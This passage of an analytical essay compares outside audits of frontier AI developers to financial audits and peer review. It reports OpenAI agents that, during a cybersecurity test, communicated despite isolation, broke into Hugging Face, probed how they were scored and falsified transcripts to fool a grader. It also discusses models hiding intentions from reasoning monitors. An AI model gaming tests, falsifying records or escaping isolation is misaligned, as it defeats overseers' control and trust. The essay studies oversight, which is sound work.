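At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they can catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. They would expect to detect most concealment only at AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit would therefore provide less assurance than an ordinary financial audit, in which the auditor has to look for material fraud.

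Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

No published audit appears to have reached AAL-2 by early December 2026, although the estimated date by which it would be ready has passed. METR's pilot at Anthropic had unusually deep access, but it fell well short on time and breadth because one person examined some of the company's monitoring systems for three weeks. METR's continuing work there, which Anthropic announced in October, could last long enough, but whether it qualifies will depend on how much of the company METR examines. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage wrote that AVERI, the institute he founded to promote such audits, had pilot projects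 planned at its launch.

### Time pressure and the 737 MAX

The 2023 proposal's six months of scrutiny before each release would fit comfortably within AAL-2, but outside evaluators usually get only days or weeks. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company rushes and does much of the checking itself.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as a new version of a 1960s aircraft, which required less scrutiny than a new design, and delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when this software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that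 Boeing had not told the FAA about this result. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A longer certification process would not necessarily have prevented this, because the FAA lacked information that Boeing already had. Reviewers need the right to see a developer's worrying test results, as well as time to run their own tests.

The MAX also shows the risk of scaling scrutiny to the size of a change. Lighter scrutiny for modest changes is reasonable only if someone with no stake in the decision judges which changes are modest. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as a familiar aircraft. An AI developer would have similar reasons to call a new model a minor update, and the EU code adds another by exempting models similar to safe ones.

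Anderljung's recommendation has changed since 2023. Charnock and colleagues, including Anderljung, want reviewers to work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. That suits companies whose systems change all the time, and it covers models they use only internally. But continuous review doesn't make the developer wait, as a fixed review period before release does, so reviewers would need some way to delay a release when they find something serious.

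### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. The two organisations published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

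Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not directly retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure or query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

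METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Many wrongly believed that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsification, all of it small in scale as far as METR could tell. A standard benchmark would probably not have revealed any of this, because its designers would have had to imagine hundreds of agents organising themselves to cheat.

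The investigation also shows how much a few extra days can matter. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Financial auditors use the same method when they trace shipping documents to sales records to find unrecorded sales. The check worked here because the messages and transcripts were separate records.

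The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for much of the analysis. These copies made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, analysing 3 million equally long transcripts would cost over $900 million. The cost estimates for the four assurance levels also look low by comparison, since the $400,000 covered six days' work on a single incident.

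The inquiry was open-ended, but only within seven questions agreed between OpenAI and the investigators. These left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained about the narrow scope and about OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. The findings are good evidence of what these agents did, but much weaker evidence of how often OpenAI's agents behave this way.

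OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If scrutiny depended only on how many people use a model, the prototype would have received almost none.

### Standard tests or free exploration

Financial auditors follow common procedures, so investors can compare the results and inspectors can check the auditors' work. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) similarly calls for public, standardised tools for testing AI. Taylor runs an AI company, but he also set up the US government's AI testing centre. Public standards would let a regulator hold every developer to the same requirement and make it harder for companies to seek out an easy test.

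Developers who know a test in advance can prepare for it, even without meaning to cheat, by fixing whatever it measures and neglecting the rest. Exploration is harder to prepare for and can uncover faults that nobody has listed. But results from two teams that explore different things are hard to compare, and a regulator can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a lazy one.

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard process in which auditors choose their own methods and can change the scope as problems emerge. They also want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it can't train a model to pass. The proposal is a sensible compromise, but it does not make the exploratory work of different audit teams comparable. A regulator could partly solve this problem by planting faults in a model and counting how many each team finds, though this would measure only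 their skill at finding the kinds of fault someone had thought to plant.

Regulators can also enforce the conditions for a good search without prescribing its steps. They can require a minimum number of weeks, access to named systems and staff, enough computing power, and a right to pursue unexpected findings. METR had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill for its second and third visits.

Exploration can also improve the standard tests. The researchers who drove Volkswagens on ordinary roads were not following the official procedure and, unlike regulators, had no power to punish the company. In 2017 the EU made road testing part of the approval process for new car models.

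## Judging the evidence and reporting the result

After the testing, someone has to decide whether the evidence supports what the developer claims. Much of this work is reading a long written argument and looking for flaws in it, as a journal's referees do. Researchers have tested referees on this task and found that they do it poorly.

### How reliable referees are

In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that 418 to 522 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. Some reviewers had short training between papers, which helped only slightly. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every planted error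 and some found none.

Journals usually ask two or three referees to review a paper. If each independently finds 29 percent of the errors, three will together find about 64 percent, or roughly six of the nine. The true figure is probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. Medicine also has settled rules for running and reporting a trial, so its referees know what to look for. Referees of AI safety reports have far fewer such rules to guide them.

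Referees also disagree about the overall verdict. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. Each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, so most of their agreement was about rejections. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) points out that half of the accepted papers would have been different with a different committee.

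NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a disagreement rate of 23.0 percent. Two committees that each accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35 percent, of them. The actual disagreement rate was therefore about a third lower than chance would produce.

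Conference committees have limited places to fill and care about novelty as well as correctness, so they have more room to disagree than someone who only has to decide whether a safety argument holds. But opinions about AI safety research also vary. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had compared, and estimated that humans match the experts' choices 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

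One favourable review is therefore fairly weak evidence. A developer could give the same safety report to two outside teams that don't confer and publish both reviews, which would show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

### Refereeing a safety report

A referee who sees only a manuscript can't tell what the authors left out or got wrong about their own work. METR had much more information when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting against the company's intentions in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe.

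Between August and October 2025, METR read the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact. It also saw a critique by another team at Anthropic, sample data from earlier tests, and Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad intentions without writing them down in its reasoning, so Anthropic could miss them.

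The checklist exposed a mistake on this point that careful reading would not have uncovered. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions, which makes its written reasoning worse evidence. Anthropic first told METR that training had rewarded such reasoning only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

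METR's checklist resembles the letter that a company's managers must sign for their financial auditor, confirming that they have disclosed everything relevant. In the US, an executive who knowingly misleads the auditor of a listed company breaks securities law. METR relied much more on Anthropic's good faith. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview when it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

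OpenAI's gpt-oss review was closer to ordinary refereeing. Before releasing the gpt-oss-120b model for anyone to download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could do with it. Repeating this work would have taken a lot of computing power, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods instead.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, although METR's own tally adds up to eight. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth. For example, OpenAI corrected one biology test that had overestimated what models could do and reran it on every model. OpenAI's model card lists the recommendations the company adopted and those it rejected, much as an author replies to referees.

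The review was useful but narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. A journal editor can reject a paper if the referees' objections are convincing, but METR could not block the release of gpt-oss or Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already been publicly available for weeks when METR (2026) published its review of the model's sabotage risk report in March.

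In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond refereeing and tested each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model, meaning one that works against its developers' intentions. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were too willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

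A rival has the right expertise and a commercial reason to find faults, but it may be lenient because it expects to be reviewed in turn. Before the PCAOB existed, the large audit firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review at around the time Enron collapsed. The cross-tests between AI developers did produce unflattering findings, but two companies can stop testing each other whenever either dislikes the results.

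### Stating a verdict

A referee can send the editor several pages of mixed comments. A financial auditor has to choose between four opinions. The favourable one, that the accounts are fairly stated, is called clean (or "unqualified"). The other three depend on what went wrong and how far the problem spreads:

| Problem | Confined to part of the accounts | Affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
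| The auditor finds a material misstatement | Qualified opinion: fair except for this item | Adverse opinion: not fairly stated |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: fair except for what the auditor could not check | Disclaimer: no opinion |

The US securities regulator generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with any of these three opinions. This gives the company a strong reason to correct its accounts, or find the missing evidence, before the auditor signs, so the threat of a bad opinion has most of its effect before the public sees anything.

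AI reviewers have no agreed set of verdicts, so readers have to interpret each one. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

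An accountant might call this a clean opinion on the conclusion and an adverse opinion on the document. Both opinions are worth knowing, but a headline would probably include only the clean one. METR published its review of the original document alongside a second review that considered Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. Most journals publish only the corrected paper, so readers don't learn how weak the first draft was.

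Even a standard verdict can mislead people. An auditor who gives a clean opinion promises only reasonable assurance about the accounts, and a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt. Yet many people assume that a clean opinion means the company is healthy and free of fraud. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap.

In a 1993 paper based on a survey of auditors and the public in New Zealand, Brenda Porter divided the gap between public expectations and auditors' performance into three parts. She attributed about half of it to standards that required less of auditors than the public could reasonably expect, about a third to unreasonable expectations, and the rest to auditors failing to do what the standards already required. If these estimates are roughly right, explaining audits better to the public would close less than half of the gap.

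The same gap is opening up in AI. "METR agrees that the risk is low" sounds the same each time, but the work behind it varies enormously. METR spent more than two months on the 2025 sabotage report and saw a good deal of private evidence. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

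METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 in March also depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, so nobody could have given the same verdict before the release, when it would have been most useful. A label such as the AI Assurance Levels would show how deeply a reviewer had looked, but reviewers would also need to state what each verdict relied on.

### What an AI auditor would audit against

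An accountant can call a profit figure wrong because there are set rules for calculating it. In AI, the nearest equivalents to a financial statement are the system card, in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and the broader risk report. The nearest equivalent to an accounting standard is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will watch for and what it will do when a model has them. But each developer writes its own framework, so the frameworks don't provide a common standard for judging these reports.

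Many of the claims are also too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify. She worries that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control.

The gpt-oss review ran into this problem. Of METR's urgent recommendations, OpenAI only partly met one, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had set thresholds internally in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether gpt-oss fell well below OpenAI's threshold or just below it,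 or whether it would have crossed another developer's threshold.

An accurate claim can also give the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Financial auditors ask whether accounts present a company's position fairly, which is a better question here than whether each sentence is true.

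Reviewers can push developers to make more precise claims. Anthropic's 2025 report argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR suggested stating how long a task had to be before the claim applied, which would give a later reviewer something to test. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which began in November 2026, starts from four specific claims, quoted in full by Mowshowitz. One is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. Another is that "strong" evaluations don't bring out such behaviour, so Apollo and its readers still have to decide what counts as strong.

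Another answer is to audit a narrower question. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect such reviews to make developers follow their frameworks more closely and to give staff, investors and the public some assurance that they do. The reviews also cost money, risk leaks, and can damage a company's reputation if the result is bad. The risk to its reputation is also the main reason a company would take the review seriously.

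Compliance reviews resemble an audit of internal controls more than an audit of accounts. A reviewer can check whether the company ran the promised tests before a release, whether the right people saw the results, and whether the promised safeguards were working. Reviewers can do this now because it doesn't require settling how dangerous the model is. But a company with a weak framework can still comply fully, and one that expects to fail a review can rewrite its framework beforehand. A reviewer also can't find a breach of a rule that leaves the decision to holistic judgement. The reviews would be more useful if the reviewer also had to report how demanding the framework is and what has changed since the last review.

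### Who sees the findings

Most developers that let reviewers see private information keep some control over what the reviewers publish:

| Review | Developer's power | What the developer did with it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss, October 2025 | Review and approval before publication | Had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | Changed nothing |
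| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Redacted nothing, but gave feedback that led to minor changes |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information | Reports still to come |

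A veto can affect a review even if the developer never uses it, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. METR admitted to a similar pressure in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied four companies, reported that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The hardest case is METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for profit, but the redactions leave readers with conclusions they can't check.

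Investors can't check an auditor's evidence because they see only a short opinion, not the detailed working papers. They have some reason to trust the opinion because PCAOB inspectors can read those papers and punish the auditor for poor work. No public body routinely inspects METR's evidence this way. Letting a regulator or a second evaluator read the full version would solve much of the problem without giving Anthropic's secrets to its competitors.

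Until then, the most useful safeguard is the right to describe what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. When a client refuses to sign the usual representation letter, a financial auditor goes further and normally disclaims an opinion or resigns.

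Some findings mainly serve the company being studied. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models at OpenAI primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some results. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises insights for both the company and the public from a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Private advice can help a company fix faults quickly, but an adviser who reports mainly to the client is not doing an auditor's job.

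### What happens after a bad result

When a US financial auditor finds a likely illegal act, it has to make sure the company's audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and management fails to deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which then has one business day to tell the securities regulator. If the board doesn't, the auditor must tell the regulator itself. A listed company that changes auditors has to announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the previous auditor.

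An AI reviewer can usually only publish its findings and try to persuade the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can't make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can ask for an outside review of the risk report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so when the risk report came out.

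METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, so none of them tested what Anthropic would do if a reviewer found the risk unacceptable. A developer could state in advance, in its framework, which findings would delay a release or restrict a model already in use, and who could lift the restriction. The reviewer would also need a duty to tell a regulator if the developer ignored such a finding, because a non-disclosure agreement could otherwise keep the finding from the public.
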